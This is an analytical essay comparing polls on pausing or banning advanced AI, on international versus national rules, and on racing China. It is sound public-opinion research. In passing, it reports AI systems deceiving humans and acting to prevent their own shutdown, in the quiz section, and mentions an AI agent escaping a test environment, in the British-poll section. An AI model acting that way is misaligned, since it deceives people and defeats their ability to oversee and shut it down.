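| Pollster and date | Sponsor or publisher | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, Sept–Oct 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults | Support or oppose slow, heavily regulated development | 73% support |
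| Same poll | Same | Same | Support or oppose an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% support |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Itself | 1,007 likely US voters | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Same poll | Same | Same | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| Same poll | Same | Same | A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
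| Data for Progress, Sept 2026 | Itself | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence | 68% to 25% |
| Public First, Sept 2026 | Politico | Over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | Pause or continue | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
| AP-NORC, Oct 2026 | Itself | US adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |

### Why a ban can win two-thirds of voters or a fifth

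Data for Progress found 68% support for a ban in September, three months after the AI Policy Institute found 21%. The institute got results almost as far apart within a single survey, so the gap does not necessarily mean that voters changed their minds over the summer.

Most of the difference comes from the alternative offered. The institute's ban would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred it to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over mandatory standards.

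The institute repeated the test with local data centres, wording the ban identically both times. Support for banning them was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when it was one with safeguards.

When a poll asks only whether people support or oppose a ban, they have to imagine the alternative. Congress had not passed any law on frontier AI by September 2026, so many voters probably compared the Sanders-Casar bill with the status quo, which is closer to no regulation than to mandatory standards. In that case, the 68% should be compared with the institute's 63%, and most of the contradiction disappears.

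The answer format affects results, but not enough to explain the difference between 21% and 68%. The AIMS survey, whose wording appears in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), asked US adults whether they agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and with the same sentence beginning "I oppose". Comparing the two answers gives a rough idea of people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. In 2023, 71% agreed with the first and 37% with the second. These add up to 108%, so if both figures cover the same people, at least 8% agreed with both statements. If the tendency to agree inflated both answers equally, it added at least four points to each.

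The phrase "until proven safe" makes a ban easier to accept, because people can support it whether they expect proof next year or never. In the Bryson Gillette poll, only 30% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, so the option of waiting for proof more than doubled the share opposed to going ahead now. Respondents in these polls didn't have to say who would judge the proof or how safe AI would need to be. But the phrase doesn't guarantee a majority. The ban that got 21% when offered as an alternative to mandatory standards was also temporary, and voters who could require safety directly saw less need to stop development first.

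Support also depends on what the ban covers. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so banning it wouldn't take away anything people already use. The institute's ban would cover any system more powerful than those of June 2026, including the next version of an ordinary chatbot. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 17% of respondents would never allow AI that matches skilled human experts, and 30% would never allow superhuman AI.

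Support also tends to fall as a proposal gets closer to law. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists several questions that YouGov asked for the AI Policy Institute that year. After reading brief arguments, 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. On another question, 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly. A smaller share, 49%, supported a "legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", and 25% opposed it. Going slowly and deliberately sounds like common sense, and few people will say they want the opposite, but a legal pause means punishing those who break it.

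Arguments given before the question may well affect support for a pause, and YouGov tested this. On April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, which 69% supported. A few days later, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 citizens to three versions of the question. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the original wording and 60% when the question also included critics' claim that a pause threatened enormous benefits.

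YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But with about 333 people per version, each figure has a margin of error of at least five points, so the experiment would have missed a modest effect. More surprisingly, support under the original wording was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. Respondents to the first poll had just answered a question about whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and the open letter was more recent news. Either could have affected the results more than the arguments in the question did.

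Which figure matters to a politician depends on what else is up for a vote. The 63% would be relevant if Congress had to choose between a ban and doing nothing. If a bill with mandatory testing were also available, most of the ban's supporters could back that bill instead. The 78% who preferred standards to no regulation should carry less weight with a politician, because the alternative was unusually weak. It placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, whereas even David Sacks, who opposes the pacing campaign, would let people sue the companies.

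Voters who choose standards may also be choosing a limit without realising it. The institute's standards would require guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control, so a strict regulator would have to stop any model whose developer couldn't build them. Similarly, 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, although the institute notes that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. Taken literally, a guarantee would forbid those systems until someone solves that problem, but most respondents probably had something simpler in mind, like a power button.

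The political divide also depends on the wording. In June, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. In Politico's poll, 58% of Kamala Harris voters wanted a pause. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. Because the parties agree on requiring safety but disagree more about stopping, bipartisan support is easier to win for a testing law than for a pause.

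### Has support grown since 2023?

No pollster appears to have repeated the 2023 pause question in 2026, so the trend has to be estimated from answers to different questions. For a cautious baseline, we can use an April 2023 online survey of 2,444 US adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, which weighted the answers to match the population. It told respondents that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others disagreed, and offered a neutral answer. It found that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

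The polls are easier to compare if people who didn't take a side are left out. Among the rest, 67% supported a pause in the Rethink Priorities poll, 75% in the YouGov version that gave both sides' arguments, and 61% in Politico's American sample from September 2026. Support for a pause therefore shows no sign of growth and may have fallen.

But the 2023 question was about a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI, while Politico's pause had no end date and applied to further development in general. People who would accept the first might well refuse the second. Nearly as much support for a much bigger demand could mean that opinion has moved towards limits, but we can't separate the two explanations without asking the old question again.

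Support for a ban on the most advanced systems looks similarly stable. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 63% of US adults supported banning AI smarter than humans, five points below support for the Sanders-Casar bill. The question about the bill also included a pause and a regulator, and was put to likely voters, so the five-point difference is weak evidence that support has grown.

There is better evidence that the share of people who think AI is moving too fast has grown. In 2023, 49% of AIMS respondents said so, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were uncertain. In February 2026, Pew asked a question with similar answer options, and 63% said AI was moving too quickly. Most of the comparisons above involve less similar questions, and differences in wording alone probably wouldn't produce a 14-point gap. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who told Pew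 they were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed. People may have noticed that AI has been advancing faster without becoming more worried about it overall.

In September 2023, AI Impacts reviewed about 28 surveys and concluded that most Americans preferred slowing AI to accelerating it and supported pausing some AI development, but did not support banning AI. Three years later, this still fairly describes what people choose when given several options.

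### Are these opinions too shallow to matter?

Rethink Priorities warned that polls on such an unfamiliar subject may record "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up because they were asked. In its own survey, 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. In the September 2026 poll that Gold reported, AI came last among 13 issues that voters cared about, although half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. People who give AI so little thought could drop their support for a pause as soon as someone explains its drawbacks.

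Some answers in the Bryson Gillette poll look like pseudo-opinions. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. The respondents who scored lowest on a quiz about AI's abilities put an immediate pause among their three favourite approaches, but they were also unusually likely to support unrestricted development, at 39%. If people who know little about AI approve of nearly everything on a list, their approval of a pause is weak evidence that they want one.

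However, if this support were shallow, it should fall sharply when people hear the other side, and so far it mostly hasn't. YouGov found about the same support whether or not its question included the critics' claim. Rethink Priorities used a more neutral question and found less support, but twice as many people still favoured a pause as opposed it. Neither counterargument was very strong, though, since each was about a sentence long and didn't tell people what they personally would lose.

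Bryson Gillette made more effort to inform respondents, describing expert-level AI and having them rate seven reasons to develop it and six reasons not to. The best argument for development was curing diseases, which 83% thought was a good reason. Even so, 56% wanted such AI either never developed or developed only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. At least 39% of adults therefore accepted the argument about diseases and still wanted such AI delayed or never developed. They had at least considered a serious downside of their position, although it is easier to agree in a survey that cures matter than to wait for one.

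The forced choices in the AI Policy Institute's survey are also too consistent to be random. Voters preferred standards to a ban, a ban to no regulation, and standards to no regulation by the widest margin. We would expect this pattern if most people had a rough but genuine ranking of the three. They may not have thought about how any of them would work, though. Words like "safety" and "guardrails" are attractive in themselves, and a detailed bill would give opponents more to attack.

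Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, raised a different objection to Politico's results. Digi24 reported that Chilson saw a typical technology panic, in which people suffer few harms today but have heard many frightening stories about the future. In every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. Chilson expects fear to fade as people gain experience with AI.

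There is some evidence that using AI reassures people about its development. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 30% of those who didn't want expert-level AI developed under current conditions had never used AI tools, while 40% of those happy for development to continue used them daily. But people who like a technology use it more, so this doesn't show that using AI reassured them. In YouGov's 2023 experiment, frequent users were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause. They were also more likely to oppose one, because fewer of them were unsure. Using AI may do more to help people form an opinion than to reassure them.

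The Future of Life Institute disagrees with Chilson and emphasises that better-informed people want tighter safeguards. Among the highest scorers on Bryson Gillette's quiz, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. However, the quiz isn't a neutral measure of knowledge. People earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, which are the facts campaigners cite most often. Even if those answers are correct, anyone who has followed the warnings closely would score well, so some of the link between knowledge and caution comes from the choice of questions.

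The trend so far also doesn't fit Chilson's prediction. Far more Americans had used AI by 2026 than in 2023, but more also thought it was moving too fast. Experience with AI may still ease that concern.

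## Support for international over national control

In the survey for *AI Governance*, by the American AI policy organisation Fathom, 83% of Americans supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) until the risks are better understood. Support fell to about half when Fathom asked about international coordination to manage the slowdown. So people can want limits on AI without wanting international ones, and most polls on a pause or a ban don't separate the two. For example, the 68% of likely voters who backed the Sanders-Casar bill in September 2026 were supporting an American law, which couldn't stop a developer in China.

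### How a conjoint experiment works

The most detailed evidence on national and international control comes from the conjoint experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg published in July 2026. The survey company Dynata ran it in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from its online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 respondents in each country. Dynata used quotas and weights to match each country's population by age, gender and education.

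Respondents saw two proposals for regulating AI side by side and chose the one they preferred. The proposals varied in three ways. The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules. The rules would apply either nationally or internationally, and an introduction explained international rules as ones that many countries agree on. A computer picked the version of each feature at random, so one person might have to choose between national safety rules from a government and international innovation rules from technology firms. Each respondent made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

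The advantage over an ordinary question is that respondents can't approve of everything. International cooperation is bundled with other features, some unwelcome, so respondents' choices show how much they care about it compared with the rest.

Researchers measure the effect of each version of a feature by its marginal mean, the share of proposals containing that version that respondents chose. Respondents choose exactly one proposal from each pair, so a version that made no difference to anyone would have a marginal mean of 50%. The other features vary at random, so their effects cancel out. Respondents chose proposals for safety about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 points. The gap between international proposals, at about 51.5%, and national ones, at about 48.5%, was three points, a quarter as large.

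Both gaps look smaller than they would if every pair had offered the choice. There were eight possible proposals and the computer never paired two identical ones, so in three pairs out of seven both proposals were national or both were international. If we leave out the pairs that didn't offer the relevant choice, there is a real but slight preference for international rules over national ones, about 53% to 47%, while safety beat innovation by about 61% to 39%.

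Respondents chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, so coming first helped a proposal four times as much as being international did. The order was random, so this does not bias the results, but it suggests that many people chose quickly. About 39% also failed an attention check, which required them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only radio and TikTok. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences, so inattention probably made support for international rules look slightly weaker than it was.

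Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Making a proposal international raised its rating by only 0.06 points, and even the less popular versions of each feature scored above the midpoint of 4, so most people would accept either kind of rule. Few voters are likely to object to a treaty, or to reward a government for seeking one, just because the rules are international.

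### The two leading AI powers are the exceptions

The average does not show the large differences between countries. The table gives the effect of each feature on a proposal's chance of winning, in percentage points. A minus sign means respondents preferred the national version.

| Country | Safety over innovation | International over national |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 14.2 | 7.0 |
| India | 3.0 (could be chance) | 5.4 |
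| Brazil | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 4.2 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 0.4 (could be chance) |
| China | 1.3 (could be chance) | −4.0 |

Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules. The margin of error on the American figure is about ±1.3 points, so any preference for international rules is probably below two points. Chinese respondents preferred national rules by about as much as Brazilians and Germans preferred international ones. An international limit on frontier AI depends mainly on the United States and China, the only two countries in the experiment whose people don't lean towards international rules.

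Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where people's views tend to follow their country's competitive position. South Africans have little influence over AI under national rules, because the leading developers are elsewhere, and would gain some under international rules. American and Chinese citizens would have to share influence their countries already have. The Indian result fits this explanation. Indians had at most a weak preference for safety but the second-strongest preference for international rules, so many of them may want a say over AI more than they want protection from it. However, respondents in Germany and the United Kingdom also preferred international rules, even though both countries have substantial AI industries.

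Chinese respondents' preference for national rules was much smaller than their 10-point preference for rules made by governments rather than technology firms. Added together, the estimated effects imply that a Chinese respondent would choose government-made safety rules about 58% of the time if they were national and 54% if they were international. An American respondent would choose either version about 60% of the time. People in both countries would therefore choose international safety rules more often than not, though the alternatives in the experiment were often unappealing and included rules written by technology firms to promote innovation.

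The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. That makes sense, because one country's weapons threaten people in other countries, while software that schedules warehouse shifts mostly affects the staff. But even on warfare, Americans had no significant preference and Chinese respondents strongly favoured national rules.

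All three subjects are uses of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about a cap on how capable AI may become, so their results are only indirect evidence on support for an international limit on development. People might support international control more strongly for a cap, since a country that stops alone can be overtaken, and the warfare result suggests that people consider cross-border danger. But they might support it less strongly, because a leading country would give up more under a cap than under a shared rule about facial recognition. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

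### Worried people are not especially internationalist

Lundgren and Tallberg found little sign that people who see AI as risky prefer international rules more than other people do, as would be expected if concern about AI led people to want international limits. Respondents who saw AI as a risk had a much stronger preference for safety over innovation, but their views on national and international rules differed less from everyone else's. Across the whole sample, people who saw AI as riskier were slightly less willing to work with other countries at the expense of national sovereignty, although the correlation was very weak (−0.09, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one).

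A person's general attitude to international cooperation mattered more. People who favoured working together on global problems, even if this reduced their country's sovereignty, had a sizeable preference for international AI rules, while those who opposed it had essentially none. Campaigners who make people more afraid of AI may therefore increase demand for strict rules without increasing demand for a treaty. They would also have to persuade people that national rules can't work.

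The preference for international rules also varied little with social position. In an exploratory analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. Most of the "elite" respondents are well-off citizens, and few can have unusual influence on policy. The "elite" group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker than the other group's, and its preference for governments over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. Its preference for international rules was only 1.5 points stronger, a difference that could easily be chance. If politicians resist a treaty, it is probably not because they come from a more nationalist social class, though something about holding office, such as intelligence briefings or pressure from companies, could still be the reason.

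### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey that asked Americans directly about institutions. The researchers, who work at the American research organisation RAND, surveyed 2,000 adults through its American Life Panel in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the country. Respondents first rated, on a ten-point scale, how important it is that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. 48% gave the maximum and 78% gave at least a 6.

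Respondents then chose the one body they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most popular answer. More than half of those who picked another option chose one of the two partnerships, while the US government and private firms had moderate support. In polling from the Future of Life Institute (2025), international scientific organisations were also among the bodies that Americans most wanted to make decisions about advanced AI.

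Sargent and colleagues conclude that many Americans trust international bodies to oversee AI, even though 72% rated the importance of the United States leading in AI at 6 out of 10 or higher. They are probably right, but the combined figure doesn't show a majority for international control because it includes support for public-private partnerships, which could be entirely American, such as a government laboratory working with OpenAI.

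"None of the above" is also ambiguous. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, but people who trust nobody with powerful AI would naturally choose it too. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would have found the question especially hard to answer, since every institution listed would be operating systems they want nobody to build.

The statistical analysis is more informative about who supports a multinational partnership. It compares the odds of choosing each institution with the odds of choosing "none of the above", holding age, sex, income and the other answers constant. Each additional point in people's ratings of the importance of monitoring was associated with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership and 12% higher odds of choosing the US government. Someone who rated monitoring at 10 had nearly three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership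 as a similar person who rated it at 5.

Worried people aren't especially internationalist, but in the seven-country survey, people who believed that AI requires regulation tended to be more willing to work with other countries (a correlation of 0.23). Wanting oversight is a different attitude from seeing AI as a risk. A person who is afraid of AI may distrust every institution, including foreign ones, while someone who believes in oversight probably already has some faith in institutions.

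Americans who were more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but this concern had no clear relationship with choosing a multinational partnership. Americans in households earning $50,000 or more were more likely than the poorest group to choose a multinational partnership, but they were also more likely to choose a public-private one, so they may simply have been more willing to name an institution.

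### American support depends on what "international" means

Other polls also show that Americans are divided. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI. The institute compared these standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and presented the argument that AI's dangers cross borders and the counterargument that an agreement could constrain American companies while China carries on without restrictions. In *AI Toplines* (2026), the institute reported that 55% supported the idea, 26% opposed it and 19% weren't sure.

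Domestic proposals got somewhat more support in the same format, with arguments on both sides. Support was 59% for government tests of national security risks, 65% for a formal safety review and 70% for cybersecurity requirements. The gap between shared standards and government tests could be due to chance, but Republicans account for most of it. Among Democrats, 55% supported shared standards and 56% supported the tests, compared with 49% and 65% among Republicans. Party loyalty may explain part of the Republican gap, because the question described testing as something the federal government was already doing under Trump.

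Balara reported an even closer division in the Fox News poll of May 2026, with 51% wanting the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanting it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose independence. The lack of a clear American preference in the seven-country experiment may therefore come from partisan disagreement rather than indifference. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to preferences over regulation, but they measured ideology with questions about income equality, private ownership and welfare, and combined the seven countries, so their analysis might not show a split between American parties over sovereignty.

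The difference between the parties matters for a treaty because the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve one, so either party can usually block it. The parties agree less on testing and safety standards when the rules are international.

Fathom surveyed 2,036 people between January 29 and February 4, 2026. Given a choice between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control of its path, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose full control. Republicans were the only group that favoured national control. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, support for international cooperation was 47% when no trade-off was stated and 34% when it would require the United States to cede control.

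If the same people answered the questions about slowing AGI and about cooperation, at least 36% of Americans wanted to slow AGI but did not support doing it through international cooperation. This seriously weakens the claim that people who support limits also support international limits. Some of those people may think cooperation would be too slow or fail. In a survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, 74% of Americans did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

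The results are not entirely consistent, however. Coordination already implies giving up some control, and 49% preferred it to full American control, but only 34% supported cooperation when the loss of control was explicit. The arrangements are much the same, but "ceding control" makes a defeat of what "coordination" presents as a benefit. An agreement would also require other governments to cede control, and people might judge it differently if pollsters described both sides' concessions.

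International cooperation can also mean working only with friendly countries. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness. When asked how the United States should develop AI, 42% preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of close allies, and 14% alone. The broad coalition was preferred by 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans, but only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone.

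That is a clear majority for building AI cooperatively with allies, but it doesn't show support for limiting AI or for cooperating with China. The AI Policy Institute also referred to coordinating with allies in its supporting argument. A person could give the internationalist answer in both polls and still oppose any agreement with China. But an agreement without China would limit only part of frontier development, and it would limit the companies Americans most want to stay ahead.

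### A treaty against autonomous weapons

Americans are much more supportive of a treaty when it would ban something specific and frightening. In *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025), 74% of adults wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control. The proposal included an international agency to enforce the ban, so it was more demanding than the shared standards that 55% of likely voters supported. Support was nearly the same among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%).

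The programme, part of the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 people from opt-in panels between July 30 and August 7, 2025. Respondents read a briefing, judged arguments that experts on both sides had reviewed, and then gave their own view. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including that enemies who used such weapons could gain an advantage over the United States and its allies. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing, including that the risk of such weapons getting out of control is too high. Many respondents must therefore have accepted that the treaty had a real drawback and still supported it.

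However, support had fallen from 81% in March 2024 to 74%, which is still a large majority. If the earlier sample was about as large, the drop is more than chance would normally produce. People hadn't turned against regulation in general, since support for five domestic AI proposals changed by no more than four points over the same period and rose slightly for two of them. Attention to AI grew between the two surveys, so this is one case where more attention came with less support for an international ban. One possible reason is that drone warfare made autonomous weapons seem more useful, or going without them more dangerous, but the survey can't confirm this.

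Much of the support for international control of autonomous weapons probably comes from dislike of the weapons themselves. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) used an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, to compare six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular in every country, and people were much less hostile to the other uses. Those who thought AI beneficial were more supportive, but surprisingly so were those who thought it risky, perhaps because they saw military AI as a necessary defence.

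A treaty against these weapons would ban a use of AI, not its development. Most people never expect to need such a weapon, but a limit on development might deny them better medical care or chatbots. The 74% therefore shows that Americans will accept, in principle, an international ban with enforcement, but it is a poor estimate of support for a ban on superintelligence.

### Polls on a superintelligence treaty

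Very few polls have asked directly about an international treaty to pause or ban superintelligence. The clearest example is a British poll that YouGov conducted for the campaign group ControlAI on October 18 and 19, 2023. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (ControlAI, 2023) reports that 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, while 78% supported and 8% opposed a global watchdog to regulate AI.

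In the ControlAI poll, making the rule international didn't seem to reduce support. A similar share, 57%, supported slowing the increase in AI capabilities, with 24% opposed. In the Fathom survey, by contrast, American support dropped sharply, from 83% to about half. One explanation is that Britain has less of a lead to give up. Another is that the ControlAI poll asked about support without mentioning any loss of British sovereignty, and the Fathom survey also found more support before it mentioned such a loss.

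The treaty was more popular among people who had voted to leave the European Union (69%) than among those who had voted to remain (60%). ControlAI takes this as evidence that attitudes to existing international institutions don't predict attitudes to new ones for AI. But in the seven-country experiment, people's willingness to sacrifice sovereignty clearly mattered. Perhaps Leave voters were responding to the word "ban" more than to the word "treaty". Remain voters were slightly more favourable than Leave voters to the watchdog, which had no ban attached (85% compared with 81%).

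The figures for the two referendum groups are consistent with the overall 60% only if people who hadn't voted in the referendum were much less supportive of the treaty. Those people may have had weaker opinions on politics. The poll was taken more than three years ago, before any AI agent had escaped a test environment and before the United States and China began to negotiate over AI.

A simple poll would best test whether people prefer international to national limits. It would describe the same ban on superintelligence to everyone, but tell a random half that it is a national law and the other half that it is a treaty binding the United States and China. The difference in support between the two groups would measure the effect of making the limit international. Running the poll in both the United States and China would matter more than adding five other countries.

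## Whether people would accept limits if a rival might gain

In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. When the pollsters then asked respondents to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50%, and the share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%. This is the best evidence for the common objection that people tell pollsters they support limits on AI in the abstract but drop that support when they hear that a rival may pull ahead.

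Support fell by about a quarter, so the objection is partly right. But support for limits still exceeded opposition by 17 points, even though the pollsters had just reminded people of the main argument against limits. The poll is at least two years old, and asking people the same question twice may encourage some to change their answer.

### How much Americans care about leading

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72% of respondents rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. The same share, 72%, answered 6 or more when asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader. RAND concluded that the public emphatically shares the Trump administration's view of AI as a race the country must win.

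The figures in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* look less emphatic. In June 2026, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. The first two groups total 77%, so the two surveys may differ mainly in their threshold for counting leadership as important. The share calling it extremely or very important was highest among Republicans (54%, compared with 34% of Democrats) and people aged 65 and over (56%, compared with 26% of those under 30).

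Neither survey asked what people would give up for the lead in AI. The AP-NORC poll of October 2026 didn't either, but it asked how important several aims were, so we can compare them. The Los Angeles Times reported that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while around half said the same about competing with China.

People can also rate national advantage and safety rules highly without noticing any conflict between them. In the Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, so at least 59% wanted both.

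Many people don't think the United States is ahead in AI. Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called them equal and 33% weren't sure. People elsewhere also tend to see China as ahead, according to a Public First poll reported by The Next Web. This could weaken the argument that a limit would give up America's lead, but it could also strengthen the case for racing, since someone who thinks China is ahead may want to catch up before agreeing to stop.

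### What people choose when they can't have both

Forced choices are more informative, but pollsters have described the choice in very different ways. In December 2025, Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters what the top priority of US policy on AI development should be. 80% chose careful development "to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19% chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and other nations. Fox News didn't tell respondents that careful development would mean falling behind, so some of the 80% may have assumed that the US could be careful and still lead.

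The wording of an older poll by the AI Policy Institute made caution even easier to choose. In the June 2024 poll of 1,040 people, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, according to TIME. The institute described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter who wanted to beat China could also pick it. In another question, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to race for a decisive advantage over China. The first option would also restrain China, assuming the United States could make it comply.

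A poll by TechNet (2025), a technology industry group, made the opposite choice easy. It found that 62% agreed that making it easy for startups and small businesses to develop AI models was important to help the United States avoid being overtaken by China, while 15% disagreed. The statement didn't mention any risk from AI, and few people want to make things harder for small businesses. Someone could agree with it and still choose careful development in the Fox News poll.

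Two polls in 2026 were clearer about what the US might lose by being cautious. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April preferred stricter regulation, even if it meant potentially ceding the lead to China. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it on those terms. In a survey by the same firm a year earlier, majorities wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development, but also preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive.

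The Politico poll of September 2026 was less favourable to limits. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Americans were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind". *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that nearly half of Trump voters said the United States shouldn't let other countries overtake it, even if keeping its advantage meant taking risks. When the same poll asked about a pause without mentioning rivals, Americans favoured it by 48% to 31%. Much of that lead seems to have disappeared when the question mentioned falling behind, as we would expect if the objection were right.

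Support for limits didn't disappear in Britain, where 51% wanted a pause and 53% would accept falling behind for the sake of safety. In Canada, 53% would also accept falling behind. Neither country leads the race, so their citizens have little to lose by accepting second place. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that only Americans and Chinese didn't lean towards international rules.

| Poll | Choice | Result |
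|---|---|---|
| Fox News, Dec 2025 | Careful development, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and others | 80% to 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Stop every country from building powerful AI, or race to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
| America's New Majority Project, by mid-2024 | Limits or speed, after considering the threat of China leading | 50% to 33% |
| Change Research, Apr 2026 | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or not | Majority for stricter rules |
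| Public First for Politico, Sept 2026 (US) | Slow down and perhaps fall behind, or keep up despite the risks | Split |
| Same poll (UK and Canada) | Same | 53% accept falling behind |

Most of these results are compatible. People want both safety and leadership, and more choose safety when they have to pick one, though the margin is smaller when the question describes the loss. The Change Research and Politico results are harder to reconcile, because both polls mentioned losing ground to a rival but only Change Research found majority support for caution. The most likely reason is that Change Research offered stricter rules while Politico asked about slowing down, and Americans usually prefer rules to a slowdown. The polls were also five months apart and sampled different groups, so it's hard to be sure.

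### Stopping alone and stopping together

Nearly all these questions are about a unilateral limit, in which one country restricts AI development while its rivals continue. Under an international limit, the US could pause without giving China the lead if China paused too.

Some people are conditional cooperators, who would accept a limit only if the other side did, so their answers depend on what a poll assumes about the rival. Suppose 45% of Americans would support stopping AI development whatever China does, 25% would support it only if China stopped too, and 30% would never support it. Then 55% would oppose stopping if it meant falling behind China, but 70% would support a treaty that everyone expected China to keep. Critics who cite polls about falling behind as evidence against a treaty wrongly count the conditional cooperators as opponents.

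But conditional cooperators also have to believe that the other side will comply. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats distrusted China's Communist Party. Only 4% of Americans trusted it a great deal to keep an agreement limiting AI. Someone with no trust in China would expect a treaty to limit only the United States in practice. The pollsters asked about trust without describing any inspections, though, and people might accept a treaty with a country they distrust if inspectors could catch it cheating.

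To test whether people would accept limits if a rival might gain, researchers could describe the same AI limit to everyone and randomly vary whether China also stops, whether inspectors check, and how many other countries join. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI, so the best substitutes come from climate policy, where researchers have studied this kind of question for years.

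### What the climate experiments found

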